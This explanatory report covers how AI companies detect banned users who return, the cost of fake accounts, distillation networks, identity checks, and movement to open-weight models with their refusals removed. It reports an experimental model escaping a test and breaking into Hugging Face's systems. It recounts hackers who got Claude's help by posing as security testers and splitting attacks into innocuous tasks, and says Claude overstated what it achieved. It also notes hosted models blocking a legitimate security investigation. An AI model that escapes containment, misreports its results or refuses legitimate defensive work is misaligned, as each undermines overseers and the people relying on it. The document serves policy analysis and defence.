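To link a new account to a banned one, a company needs something the two share, such as a bank card, a phone or a writing style. Returning users have a reason to hide the connection, and strangers sometimes share these things by accident. Every method therefore misses some returning users and wrongly links some people who were never banned.

### What two accounts can have in common

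OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their full methods, but the signals available to any online service fall into a few broad types.

| Signal | Why it can miss a return | Why it can match the wrong person |
|---|---|---|
| Payment details | Many accounts are free, so there is nothing to compare | Families and employers share cards |
| Phone number or email address | People change them | Phone companies give old numbers to new customers |
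| Device | People replace their devices | Households share computers, and people sell old ones |
| Network address | Addresses often change without the user doing anything | Everyone in an office or dormitory may appear under the same one |
| Behavior | A new account has little history to compare | People with the same job or hobby ask similar things |
| Identity document | The company may never have seen the banned person's document | Two people can share a name and a date of birth |

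Wrongful matches are more common than the accuracy of any one signal suggests, because a company has to compare each new account with every account it has banned. Suppose it has banned 10 million accounts, a little under Anthropic's total for the first half of 2026, and uses a signal that wrongly links two unrelated people once in a million comparisons. An innocent new customer would match ten banned accounts on average. If the company also required a match on a second, independent signal with the same error rate, it would wrongly match only about one new customer in 100,000.

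In practice, the signals are related because people who live together often share a network, a computer and a payment card. After a company bans a teenager, the person most likely to match on all three is a parent or a sister.

A case from November 2026 may be a wrongful match. A ChatGPT Pro subscriber wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had closed their account because it appeared to be linked to one the company had closed earlier. The subscriber denied ever having another account and said OpenAI rejected their appeal in about an hour, according to *ChatGPT突现封号风波，200美元Pro用户也遭殃* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技. Outsiders can't tell whether the subscriber was being honest, but someone who never had a second account has no obvious way to prove it, and an hour leaves little time to investigate an appeal.

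A company can wrongly link fewer new accounts to banned users by demanding stronger evidence, but it will then miss more banned users who return. The right balance depends on why the company banned the user. Missing someone banned for planning violence is much worse than missing a customer from an unsupported country, so it would make sense to act on weaker evidence in the first case, perhaps by sending the new account to a human reviewer before closing it.

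Some measures limit the number of accounts without identifying anyone. Around November 2, 2026, OpenAI began restricting how many paid accounts can use the same device or payment card, according to 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026). This makes it harder to run accounts in bulk but barely affects a banned person who wants only one account.

### Who comes back, and how soon

The most detailed evidence on ban evasion comes from Wikipedia, where every edit is public. In *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022) started with Wikipedia's records of people who had secretly run more than one account and selected cases in which a person opened a new account after moderators had banned an earlier one. They excluded people who only ran several accounts at the same time, a separate problem that needs different detection methods, as *Detecting Sockpuppetry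 on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning* (2025) also points out.

Niverthi and colleagues found 8,551 pairs of accounts, each a banned account and its replacement, which moderators later banned too. They compared the first account in each pair with the accounts of other banned users who were not known to have returned.

| Median | Banned users not known to have returned | Returning users: first account | Returning users: second account |
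|---|---|---|---|
| Time active | 4 hours | 18 days | 3.5 days |
| Edits | 3 | 15 | 6 |

Half of the returning users had a new account within about five days, though some waited a year or more. Moderators usually caught the second account faster than the first, but in 31.8 percent of cases it lasted longer. The second accounts also made more edits per day, which may mean these users were more motivated or expected to have less time.

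The people who returned had been more invested in Wikipedia than those who didn't. They had also been less blatant, swearing less and using fewer obscene usernames. Similarly, on social media, casual members dropped out after a ban and committed ones moved. But moderators can spot an obscene vandal within hours, so some of the difference in activity may reflect how quickly they caught each type of user.

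The study can't show what share of banned people return. It leaves out anyone whose second account went unrecognized and anyone who came back and behaved well, which would count as a success for the ban. The only overall figure that Niverthi and colleagues cite comes from Reddit, which reported in 2020 that its volunteer moderators identified 10 percent of ban evaders. Reddit could count only the evaders it knew about, so the true share was probably lower. Its moderators couldn't see information such as network addresses, which an AI company can see for its own users.

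Niverthi and colleagues then tested whether software could do better using behavior alone. After a new account had made three edits, their model compared it with a previously banned account, based on the pages and words they had in common. Given one returning user and one innocent newcomer, the model rated the returning user as more suspicious about 85 percent of the time. In a separate test, it ranked about 50 recently banned accounts by how likely each was to belong to a known evader. The right account was in the top five 99 percent of the time and usually came first.

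These results are encouraging, but picking from 50 candidates is far easier than picking from 10 million. The test of new accounts included one returning user for every 57 innocent ones, but returning users are probably much rarer among a chatbot's new customers. Niverthi and colleagues warn moderators not to punish anyone on suspicion alone, and recommend using such tools only in egregious cases and alongside human judgment.

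A chatbot company might have more evidence than Wikipedia does for recognizing a banned user who returns, because someone who comes back to finish a piece of malware is likely to paste in the same code. But Wikipedia's edits are public. To use the same method, the company would have to compare new customers' private conversations with those of people it has banned. Nearly all the customers it checked would be innocent.

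### What a new account costs

Many services ask new users to confirm a phone number by text message, partly to make fake accounts harder to create. Sellers now offer these confirmations for a fee, and researchers at the University of Cambridge track the prices daily. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, describes their index, which covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

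In the year to July 2025, a confirmation cost an average of $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the US, $0.10 in the UK and $0.08 in Russia, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules requiring photo identification. Telecoms law can therefore make ban evasion more expensive even if AI companies change nothing. In April 2025 the UK became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms, the banks of SIM cards that supply this market. The index may eventually show whether the law raises British prices.

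The averages cover services from dating apps to online shops, so they are only a rough guide to the price of a chatbot account. The confirmations buyers pay for also sometimes fail. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large supplier's confirmations worked 21 percent of the time and another's over 90 percent.

How much these prices matter depends on how many accounts someone needs and how long each one lasts. If a confirmation costs *p* dollars and a company catches each account after *L* days, keeping *N* accounts open for a year costs

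*N* × *p* × 365 / *L*

The table compares one person who needs a single account with an operator who needs 20,000, the size of a network Anthropic found. The figures use an assumed lifetime of 3.5 days per account, which is typical of replacement accounts on Wikipedia.

| | One account | 20,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Bought once, at the US price | $0.26 | $5,200 |
| Bought once, at the Japanese price | $4.93 | $98,600 |
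| Replaced for a year, at the US price | $27 | $542,000 |
| Replaced for a year, at the Japanese price | $514 | $10.3 million |

When account prices rise and detection gets faster, a bulk operation pays more for each account and has to replace accounts more often. These effects multiply, and together they could make the operation unprofitable. They do much less to stop one person, who can afford a single account even at the higher price. A lone user may never have heard of the market for accounts, but the price is unlikely to stop someone determined.

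Identity checks are weakest against groups that have plenty of staff and need few accounts. A propaganda agency that needs five accounts may have dozens of employees whom no AI company has banned. But an operator who needs 20,000 accounts would struggle if each one required a different person. A lone person has one face and usually one passport, so a company that already has both on record has a good chance of recognizing them.

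### Organized groups that came back

In October 2024, OpenAI reported that it had banned the accounts of a Russian influence operation called Stop News. A year later, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that the operation had returned and that the company had banned a new set of accounts. A marketing company seems to have run the campaign, alongside ordinary advertising and promotions for unlicensed gambling.

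In 2024 the operation used AI-generated images unusually often, but when it returned it used ChatGPT mainly for text, including scripts for videos that it apparently made with other companies' tools. The French agency VIGINUM, which tracks foreign interference online, also found that the operation's use of AI images had "fallen drastically" after OpenAI and Meta exposed it. The exposure probably changed how the people behind the operation worked, but they continued it.

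The operation's audience was small. Its main X account had 172 followers in August 2025, and none of the account's posts had more than four retweets. Its YouTube videos did better, averaging about 5,100 views each. OpenAI lowered its assessment of the operation's reach because outside researchers had shown that the campaign's supposed partnerships with British websites were probably fictional. The low numbers therefore don't show that the 2024 ban reduced the operation's influence.

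Other operations in the same report also kept going in some form. OpenAI banned a small network, probably Chinese, that attacked the president of the Philippines, among others. Some of its X accounts kept posting after the ban, until a Philippine news site discovered them independently. OpenAI also linked a campaign that Anthropic exposed in 2025 to the people behind A2Z, an operation that OpenAI had disrupted the year before. Those people may have switched to Claude after losing access to ChatGPT, or used both from the start.

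OpenAI could recognize Stop News partly because the campaign still published on websites that posed as the same news outlets in Africa and the UK. Propaganda has to appear in public, and a campaign that changes its name loses any following it has. Someone who discusses violence with a chatbot publishes nothing, so the company can recognize a returning user only from the account itself.

Fraudsters also leave traces outside the chatbot. One person registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that in August 2026, OpenAI banned a Cambodian scam network's accounts and blocked new registrations. It isn't publicly known how many of the scammers tried to return.

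### Networks of thousands of accounts

The largest known cases of ban evasion on AI services involve companies that want to copy a model through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from doing it with Claude. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account.

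The companies reached Claude through resellers that manage large pools of accounts. One reseller had more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts open at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests, which made the copying harder to detect. Anthropic says that whenever it bans an account, "a new one takes its place". Banning one account therefore does little to disrupt a network this size.

Anthropic could still find the networks because they worked at such a large scale. Accounts that it attributes to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. Across the three campaigns, Anthropic saw similar prompts arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. This repetition revealed the campaigns, even though no single prompt would have looked suspicious. Anthropic has since tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs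 and startups, the routes these networks exploited most. It also shares technical details with other AI companies.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) describes a similar campaign, with activity going back to the first week of July. The campaign involved more than 15,000 accounts, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026). CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI connected part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but did not publish hard evidence. Both AI companies have a commercial interest in these accusations because they compete with the companies they accuse. They can establish the size of the networks more easily than who was behind them.

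These cases are weak evidence of how often a lone person returns after a ban. A reseller earns money from access and can plan for losing accounts, while a lone user may be more likely to give up. But a single new account doesn't create the patterns that exposed the networks, so a company that is good at dismantling networks of 20,000 accounts may still miss a dangerous person who returns alone.

### Who has to show identification

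Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic asks all its users for identification, but both have asked more users for it since 2025. The table combines information from Anthropic, news reports and 新智元's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？* (2026), a Chinese account of both companies' identity checks.

| Since | Company | Who faces the check | What they must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Organizations that want its advanced models through the programming interface | A physical government ID, which can verify only one organization every 90 days |
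| January 2026 | OpenAI | ChatGPT users whom its software judges to be under 18 and who want the restrictions lifted | A live selfie, an ID or both, depending on the region |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Some Claude users, for certain features or as part of safety and compliance checks | A physical government ID and sometimes a live selfie |
| June 2026 | OpenAI | At least one ChatGPT user, who posted a screenshot of the request | An ID and a live selfie video |
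| July 2026 | Anthropic | A small number of users with flagged accounts | An ID scan, a selfie and a template of the face |

Most of these checks weren't designed mainly to catch banned users. OpenAI's January check, for instance, verifies age. Its rule for organizations comes closest to that purpose, because the 90-day limit stops one person from verifying several organizations in quick succession.

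An identity check can expose a returning user only if the company has something to compare the document with. If it banned someone without learning their name, their passport won't reveal the earlier ban. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that the checks help the company prevent abuse and enforce its rules, but it doesn't say whether the company compares documents with those of people it has banned. The checks may deter some people anyway, since anyone planning a crime has a reason not to attach their name to the conversation.

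TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that some users worried about what would happen to their data when Anthropic introduced identity checks. Constantin (2026) raises similar concerns about face scans in *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. Face scans are especially sensitive because people can't change their faces after a leak. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that users have also criticized how long Persona, which carries out the checks, keeps data.

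Anthropic replies that it collects as little data as it can, doesn't train its models on it, and limits by contract what Persona may do with it. Persona stores the images, and Anthropic looks at them only when it needs to, such as during an appeal. This limits what a thief could steal from Anthropic, but not from Persona. Anthropic also says it will hand over identity data when the law requires, so an identity check can help the authorities connect a conversation with a name. People who want the police to hear about dangerous users may see this as an advantage.

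Anthropic's identity check accepts passports, driver's licenses and national identity cards from most countries, but not expired or digital versions. People who have no accepted document can't pass. Anthropic offers several attempts and a help form, but these are less useful to someone without a document than to someone whose photo was blurry.

Some people have also reported losing their accounts after showing a valid document. A Russian citizen living in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude, said the company suspended their paid account immediately after they submitted a Russian passport. Other holders of Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia described similar experiences, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). Anthropic's published rules don't list Russian citizenship as a reason for a ban, and nobody has confirmed that nationality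 caused the suspensions. If it did, a check meant to identify individuals would be excluding people because of their nationality.

**Anonymity.** Wikipedia doesn't ask editors for their real names because, as Niverthi and colleagues note, exposure could threaten some editors' careers or safety. Chatbot users can have equally good reasons to stay anonymous, such as an abusive partner or a hostile government. Anthropic's main reply is that few people face its newest identity check. According to SC Media, company spokesperson Michael Aciman said the check applies to users whose accounts have been flagged but not banned, and gives them a way to appeal instead of losing access outright. For those users, showing a passport may well be better than a ban. The argument would be weaker if Anthropic began asking everyone for identification.

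Identity checks can also drive away people who have done nothing wrong. 新智元 reported that when the screenshot of ChatGPT's identity request circulated in June, one commenter suggested immediately switching to a model on their own computer.

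## Moving to open-weight and permissive models

A person who can't get back into ChatGPT, or doesn't want to show a passport, can use a different model. Some alternatives are as good as ChatGPT. Others are weaker but almost never refuse. The alternatives also differ in whether anyone else can see what the person types.

### Where a banned user can go

| Destination | What it offers | What it lacks | Who could see the conversations |
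|---|---|---|---|
| Another leading service | Similar ability within minutes | Tolerance: it refuses many of the same requests and may ban the person too | The new company |
| A permissive service | Fewer refusals, and nothing to install | Usually some ability | The company that hosts it, if it keeps logs |
| A criminal reseller | A leading model under someone else's name, or a model altered to comply | Reliability: the seller may cheat customers or lose his accounts | The reseller, and sometimes the company whose model he resells |
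| An open-weight model on rented computers | Nearly the best ability available without a leading company's safeguards | Simplicity, and the user has to pay a cloud company | Normally only the user, though the cloud company knows who is paying |
| An open-weight model on the user's own computer | Privacy, no fees and no need for the internet | The newest abilities | Only the user |

A banned user who moves to another leading service loses little besides their chat history. The new company doesn't know what alarmed the old one. OpenAI shared technical indicators with partners after banning three groups of hackers in 2025. But a lone person banned over violent conversations leaves no malware or server addresses to share, so the next company probably won't recognize them.

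Permissive services refuse less or monitor less. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. Anyone who can use ChatGPT can use a hosted model of this kind. The host could still keep logs and ban people, so the user is relying on the host not caring enough to do so.

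Banned users can regain access to the leading models through criminal resellers. Anthropic accused networks of supplying Claude to Chinese companies this way, and a smaller seller could do the same for individuals. The model developer's refusals and detectors still apply, but any flagged request is linked to the reseller's account instead of the customer's. Other sellers may rent out altered open-weight models, as predicted in the newsletter Resilient Cyber.

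People can run an open-weight model without an account that the developer could close. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that monitoring and bans depend on controlling access, which a developer gives up permanently when it publishes the weights. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but users can undo that training.

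Removing a model's refusals used to take an expert, but free software can now do it in minutes, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a 2026 report by the broadcaster NPR, carried by Michigan Public. Hugging Face, a website where people share open-weight models, listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024.

Users often have to choose between privacy and capability. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, almost 90 times what a laptop with 16 gigabytes has. Most people who want a model this large must use a company that hosts it or rent computers, which leaves a payment record. Smaller models fit on a home computer but are further behind the leading models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks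 AI progress, found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the leading models within a year (*Open-weight models*).

### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually express the gap between open-weight models and closed models (whose developers keep the weights private) as a delay. They take an open-weight model's score on a set of tests and find when a publicly available closed model first scored as high. Raschka (2026) used this method in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* and calculated that on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

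A delay measured this way grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4.

The table adds figures from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and Epoch AI's index of general ability. It also adds hacking figures from AISI's tests and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The last two rows come from *How far behind are open models*, which analyzes 17 sets of tests.

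| Source | What the tests cover | Period | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability | December 2026 | 3 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task a model can finish | September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Barry | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Hacking | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Various abilities, public tests | Undated | 4 to 6 months |
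| *How far behind are open models* | Various abilities, private tests | Undated | 8 to 10 months |

The difference between public and private tests suggests that some of the shorter delay estimates understate how far open-weight models lag. Public test questions can end up in a model's training data, which raises its score without making it more useful. On hacking, however, the delay seems to have shrunk from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured for models released between January and September 2025.

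A short delay can still mean a sizable difference in ability, because the leading models improve quickly. The four-month delay Epoch AI reported corresponded to 8 points on its index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Leading companies may also have stronger models that they haven't released, but a banned user never had access to those.

### Why the gap matters more for some harms

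The gap matters most for difficult cyberattacks. In one of the July tests, models had to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser into working exploits. The most serious outcome lets an attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 didn't reach it in any of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models reached it in 20 on average. Another test simulated an attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32, and the best closed models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, while the two best models completed it in six and seven.

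These results overstate what a criminal would lose by switching, because the testers had turned off the American models' safeguards. Customers get versions with the safeguards on, so a hacker has to choose between a stronger model that often refuses and a weaker one that rarely does.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) made this comparison at Anthropic using GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this result, but AISI also found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of two other Chinese open-weight models. One of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task but complied when asked again a few times.

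Fasano and colleagues also say that open-weight models have caught up with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected defenders in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. That may be a slight exaggeration, because on Barry's index, GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier, which suggests that it hasn't quite reached Mythos Preview.

Repeated attempts can partly make up for a weaker model. If Kimi K3's true success rate is one in ten and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 65 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The best closed models do about as well in a single attempt. Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. AISI estimates that one long run of the network test cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. However, the simulated network had no defenders, and failed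 attempts on a real network might alert them.

Some serious attacks are also much easier than others. When a software company publishes the code for a security fix, it shows attackers where the flaw is, sometimes before users receive the update. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. A victim only had to load a web page for the attacker to read their files and steal saved passwords. A hacker banned from Claude or ChatGPT could therefore still do a lot of damage with an open-weight model, at least until companies deliver their fixes faster.

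The gap between open-weight models and the latest commercial ones matters much less for fraud and propaganda. Most of the scammers that OpenAI described in October 2025 used ChatGPT for simple jobs such as translation. An open-weight model from last year can translate a message to a victim or write a hundred social media comments. Someone who wants a companion for violent fantasies doesn't need the latest model either.

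The gap matters even less for sexual images of children. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such images, warned in 2023 that offenders could download everything they needed to make them offline, with no chance of detection. Those older tools still work, so a ban from a leading service removes only one of several sources.

It is harder to say how much the gap protects people against poisons and biological weapons, because a user may need only a few good answers. People reportedly got workable instructions from ChatGPT in or after the summer of 2025. If models that run at home are still a year or less behind, they now roughly match the leading models of that time on general tests. They may still know less biology, since small models tend to store fewer facts. Early research suggests developers can reduce dangerous answers by filtering material on biological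 weapons out of the training data.

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a test by Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI. Yoon told an altered Chinese model that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus. The model answered, which shows that its refusals were gone but not that the answer would have worked.

### Evidence that people use several models

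OpenAI said in October 2025 that it was increasingly finding groups that seemed to use more than one company's models. One Chinese-language phishing group used ChatGPT to write emails and fix its code while researching how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek. OpenAI couldn't tell whether the group went ahead with that automation.

In the same month, a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterward became Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, according to OpenAI's February 2026 report. The campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

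The user's other requests described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, running on the operators' own computers. It isn't clear that those models took over the planning ChatGPT had refused to do. The user had already drafted most of the plan and may not have needed any AI to finish it. Some of the campaign's cartoons were labeled as AI-generated, and OpenAI doesn't think its own models made them.

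The campaign seems to have achieved very little. OpenAI found YouTube videos with single-digit views, and the most popular cartoon it found on one art site had 108 views. The user reported that social media platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. Those removals and the lack of an audience probably limited the campaign more than ChatGPT's refusal did.

OpenAI only learned that the campaign had gone ahead because the user came back to ChatGPT with the status report. The company later banned the account, but if it had done so in mid-October, when it refused to help with the plan, it would probably not have found out.

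Evidence about individuals is thinner. NPR's report describes someone in a chat room for Islamic State supporters who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. This is weak evidence, since people there have reasons to boast. On a cybercrime forum, someone who wanted to make scam calls asked how to get around a model's safeguards, and another user recommended software that removes them. That exchange comes closer to showing displacement, because a model's refusals seem to have prompted the question. Nobody has reported whether the person followed the advice.

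The rise from 600 to over 6,000 altered models on Hugging Face is also weak evidence of how many dangerous people use them, because easier software lets one hobbyist publish dozens. Even a count of downloads would combine criminals with researchers and people who only wanted to see whether the software worked.

### Did the ban make them move?

These examples all show people using other models or wanting to, but none shows that a ban made someone switch. The phishing group was looking into DeepSeek while it still had ChatGPT, and the Chinese operators already ran their own models. A ban is less effective against people like these because they already know of a substitute, though the ban didn't introduce them to it.

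Suppose OpenAI bans 100 fraudsters, and a month later 60 of them are using open-weight models. If 50 of those 60 already used them before the ban, the ban caused at most 10 to start, and some of those 10 might have started anyway. The other 50 may now do more of their work on open-weight models, which is also displacement, but a count of users wouldn't show it.

Hardly anyone has measured whether banned users move to open-weight or permissive models. The company that bans a user usually can't see what they do next, and the developer of an open-weight model can't see who runs it on their own computer, either before or after a ban.

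The best-documented switch is by Hugging Face, a victim of hacking. According to preliminary accounts summarized by the Atlantic Council, an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to investigate with hosted models, but they blocked the work, so it ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers. It switched because of refusals rather than a ban, but the case shows how readily a skilled organization with its own computers can change models when the need is urgent.

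### Defenders and ordinary users

Hugging Face's investigators needed a model that would examine an attack without refusing. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that models without safeguards can help with cybersecurity research and catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at NCITE, an American counterterrorism research center, said police might use one to simulate a terrorist attack.

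Most people use open-weight models for purposes unrelated to crime or its prevention. Nearly half of the startup founders in one survey used such models in their products, according to a letter quoted by the Atlantic Council. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose disease in cassava plants with a model that runs offline on a phone. AISI says that companies can run open-weight models without sending their data to anyone, and that some safety research requires access to the weights.

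A person wrongly banned from ChatGPT can also keep working with an open-weight model, which makes a mistaken ban less harmful, especially if their appeal fails.

Experts disagree about whether open-weight models help defenders more than attackers. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that the systems that stopped one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Papadatos, of the safety organization SaferAI, considers this overstated because attackers such as ransomware gangs can change their tactics in a week, while defenders such as hospitals adapt more slowly. Delangue's argument seems strongest for organizations like his own, which have experts who can start using a new model the same day.

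Governments could try to cut off the supply of the most dangerous open-weight models. MacCarthy proposes safety reviews for all models and a ban on those that fail. Critics usually object that people around the world copy the weights within minutes of release. He replies that users still need a site like Hugging Face to get the files or a cloud company like Amazon to run them, and that American law can reach both. Pushing a model underground would make it less attractive to ordinary users, much as they avoid other things sold on the dark web.

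MacCarthy is probably right that this would deter casual users, who also dropped out first when social media communities lost their platforms. It would have less effect on people who already have a copy, or on servers abroad, which he acknowledges as the main difficulty. The developer of one tool for removing refusals told NPR that he was preparing in case Hugging Face took altered models down. He wants to keep them available because he thinks only the powerful will have unrestricted AI otherwise.

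### Does moving make a person more dangerous?

An altered open-weight model refuses fewer requests than a leading service's model, but it is also weaker and less convenient. Which difference matters more depends partly on how much help the person was getting before the ban. A rough measure of that help is the model's ability multiplied by the share of the person's requests it fulfills. As an invented example, suppose a leading model has an ability of 100, and an altered open-weight model has an ability of 60 but fulfills every request. If the leading model refused four in five of the person's requests, moving would raise the help they get from 20 units to 60. If it refused one in ten, moving would lower it from 90 units to 60. If harm rises in proportion to help, then in the formula for the harm left after a ban, the harm from a person who moves would triple in the first case and fall by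 a third in the second.

Many of the hackers that OpenAI banned probably resemble the second case. They mostly made innocent-looking requests, such as converting a file or fixing code, and assembled the results into malware elsewhere. ChatGPT helped with those requests and refused the openly malicious ones. A ban took away a skilled assistant, and an open-weight model would have done the same work less well. OpenAI also found no evidence that ChatGPT had given these groups abilities they couldn't have got from public sources, so the bans may mainly have slowed them down.

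Someone who wants encouragement for violence may resemble the first case. Hunter told NPR that some altered models respond to bomb plans with bubbly replies like "Oh, what a great idea." He worries more about their effect on an isolated person than about the information they provide. But ChatGPT's reported conversations with the Tumbler Ridge attacker suggest that leading services don't reliably discourage such people either. If the leading model was already encouraging the person, moving to an altered one may change little.

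Moving to these models is inconvenient but getting easier. A person has to learn that altered models exist, choose one that suits their computer and accept slower or poorer answers. Someone acting on impulse may give up, but a fraud group needs only one member who can set up a model for the others.

Once someone moves to a self-run model, the company also can no longer see whether a threat is getting worse. The person may still leave other traces by buying materials, posting online or confiding in a friend. Police may find the conversations on a seized computer, but probably too late to prevent a crime.

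A ban that only delays harm is worth more when someone can use the time to prevent it. Defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found over 10,000 flaws in important software before comparable models were widely available, according to Fasano and colleagues. If software companies fix a flaw while a banned hacker is waiting for a better open-weight model, the delay has prevented an attack. But if a banned user is thinking of shooting people, a delay helps only if the user changes his mind or someone who knows about the danger steps in.

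## Watching instead of banning

A company can also leave a suspicious account open and watch it more closely. The user usually doesn't know about the extra monitoring, and the company can still see what he types.

The main advantage of watching is that staff may notice when a threat gets worse. For example, someone might write in June about hating his old school, then ask in October what time its doors open. The second question means little by itself, but a reviewer who could read both conversations might call the police. A ban in June might have left the two messages in unconnected accounts, as at Tumbler Ridge.

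Watching can also help against groups. If a fraud ring has 50 accounts and the company closes the first one it finds, the closure warns the people using the other 49. Investigators who wait can follow shared payment cards or repeated prompts from one account to the next, then close all the accounts on the same day. In the meantime, the model can refuse the dangerous requests.

A company can still study an account's records after banning it. Anthropic, for example, had already banned all 832 of the hacking accounts it used to study attackers' techniques. Leaving an account open makes sense only if investigators expect to learn something new from it, such as the next victim, a linked account or a change in the user's plans.

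### Anthropic's ten-day investigation

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that investigators spent ten days mapping the Chinese spying campaign of September 2025 and banned accounts as they identified them. Resilient Cyber argues that the campaign should settle the debate in favor of visibility, but it is better evidence for detecting attackers than for leaving their accounts open to watch them.

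The investigators learned that the hackers had told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defenses, and had split each attack into technical tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the most serious steps. Claude also exaggerated its results, and some of the passwords it claimed to have stolen didn't work. Anthropic used these findings to improve its detectors.

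The hackers broke into a handful of their roughly 30 targets. At one technology company, Claude searched the databases, copied data and sorted it by its value to spies. Anthropic doesn't date the break-ins, so outsiders can't tell how many happened before anyone noticed and how many during the ten days. In one example from Anthropic, copying and sorting a database took Claude two to six hours, plus at most 20 minutes of a person's time. At that speed, hackers could copy at least three databases for every extra day an account stayed open, even working on one at a time.

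The hackers also seem to have given other teams their access to the victims' networks. Closing the Claude accounts would not have removed those teams, so Anthropic's warnings to the victims may have prevented more harm than the bans did.

### The police who ran a drug market

Dutch police carried out a much purer form of watching in 2017. On June 20, German police arrested two men suspected of running Hansa, a darknet market with up to 3,600 drug dealers, and the Dutch secretly took over the site. About two weeks later, the FBI closed AlphaBay, a far larger rival, without saying so. AlphaBay's users looked for another market, and soon more than 5,000 people a day were joining Hansa, eight times the usual number, according to WIRED's *Operation Bayonet*. The Dutch police had planned for this, and their team leader told KrebsOnSecurity (2017) that they called the newcomers "AlphaBay refugees".

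The police altered Hansa to record passwords and to copy messages before encrypting them. The messages often included buyers' home addresses. The police also deleted every photo on the site and pretended a fault had caused it. When sellers uploaded their photos again, hidden location data in the files exposed more than 50 of them. After 27 days, the police closed the site and announced what they had done.

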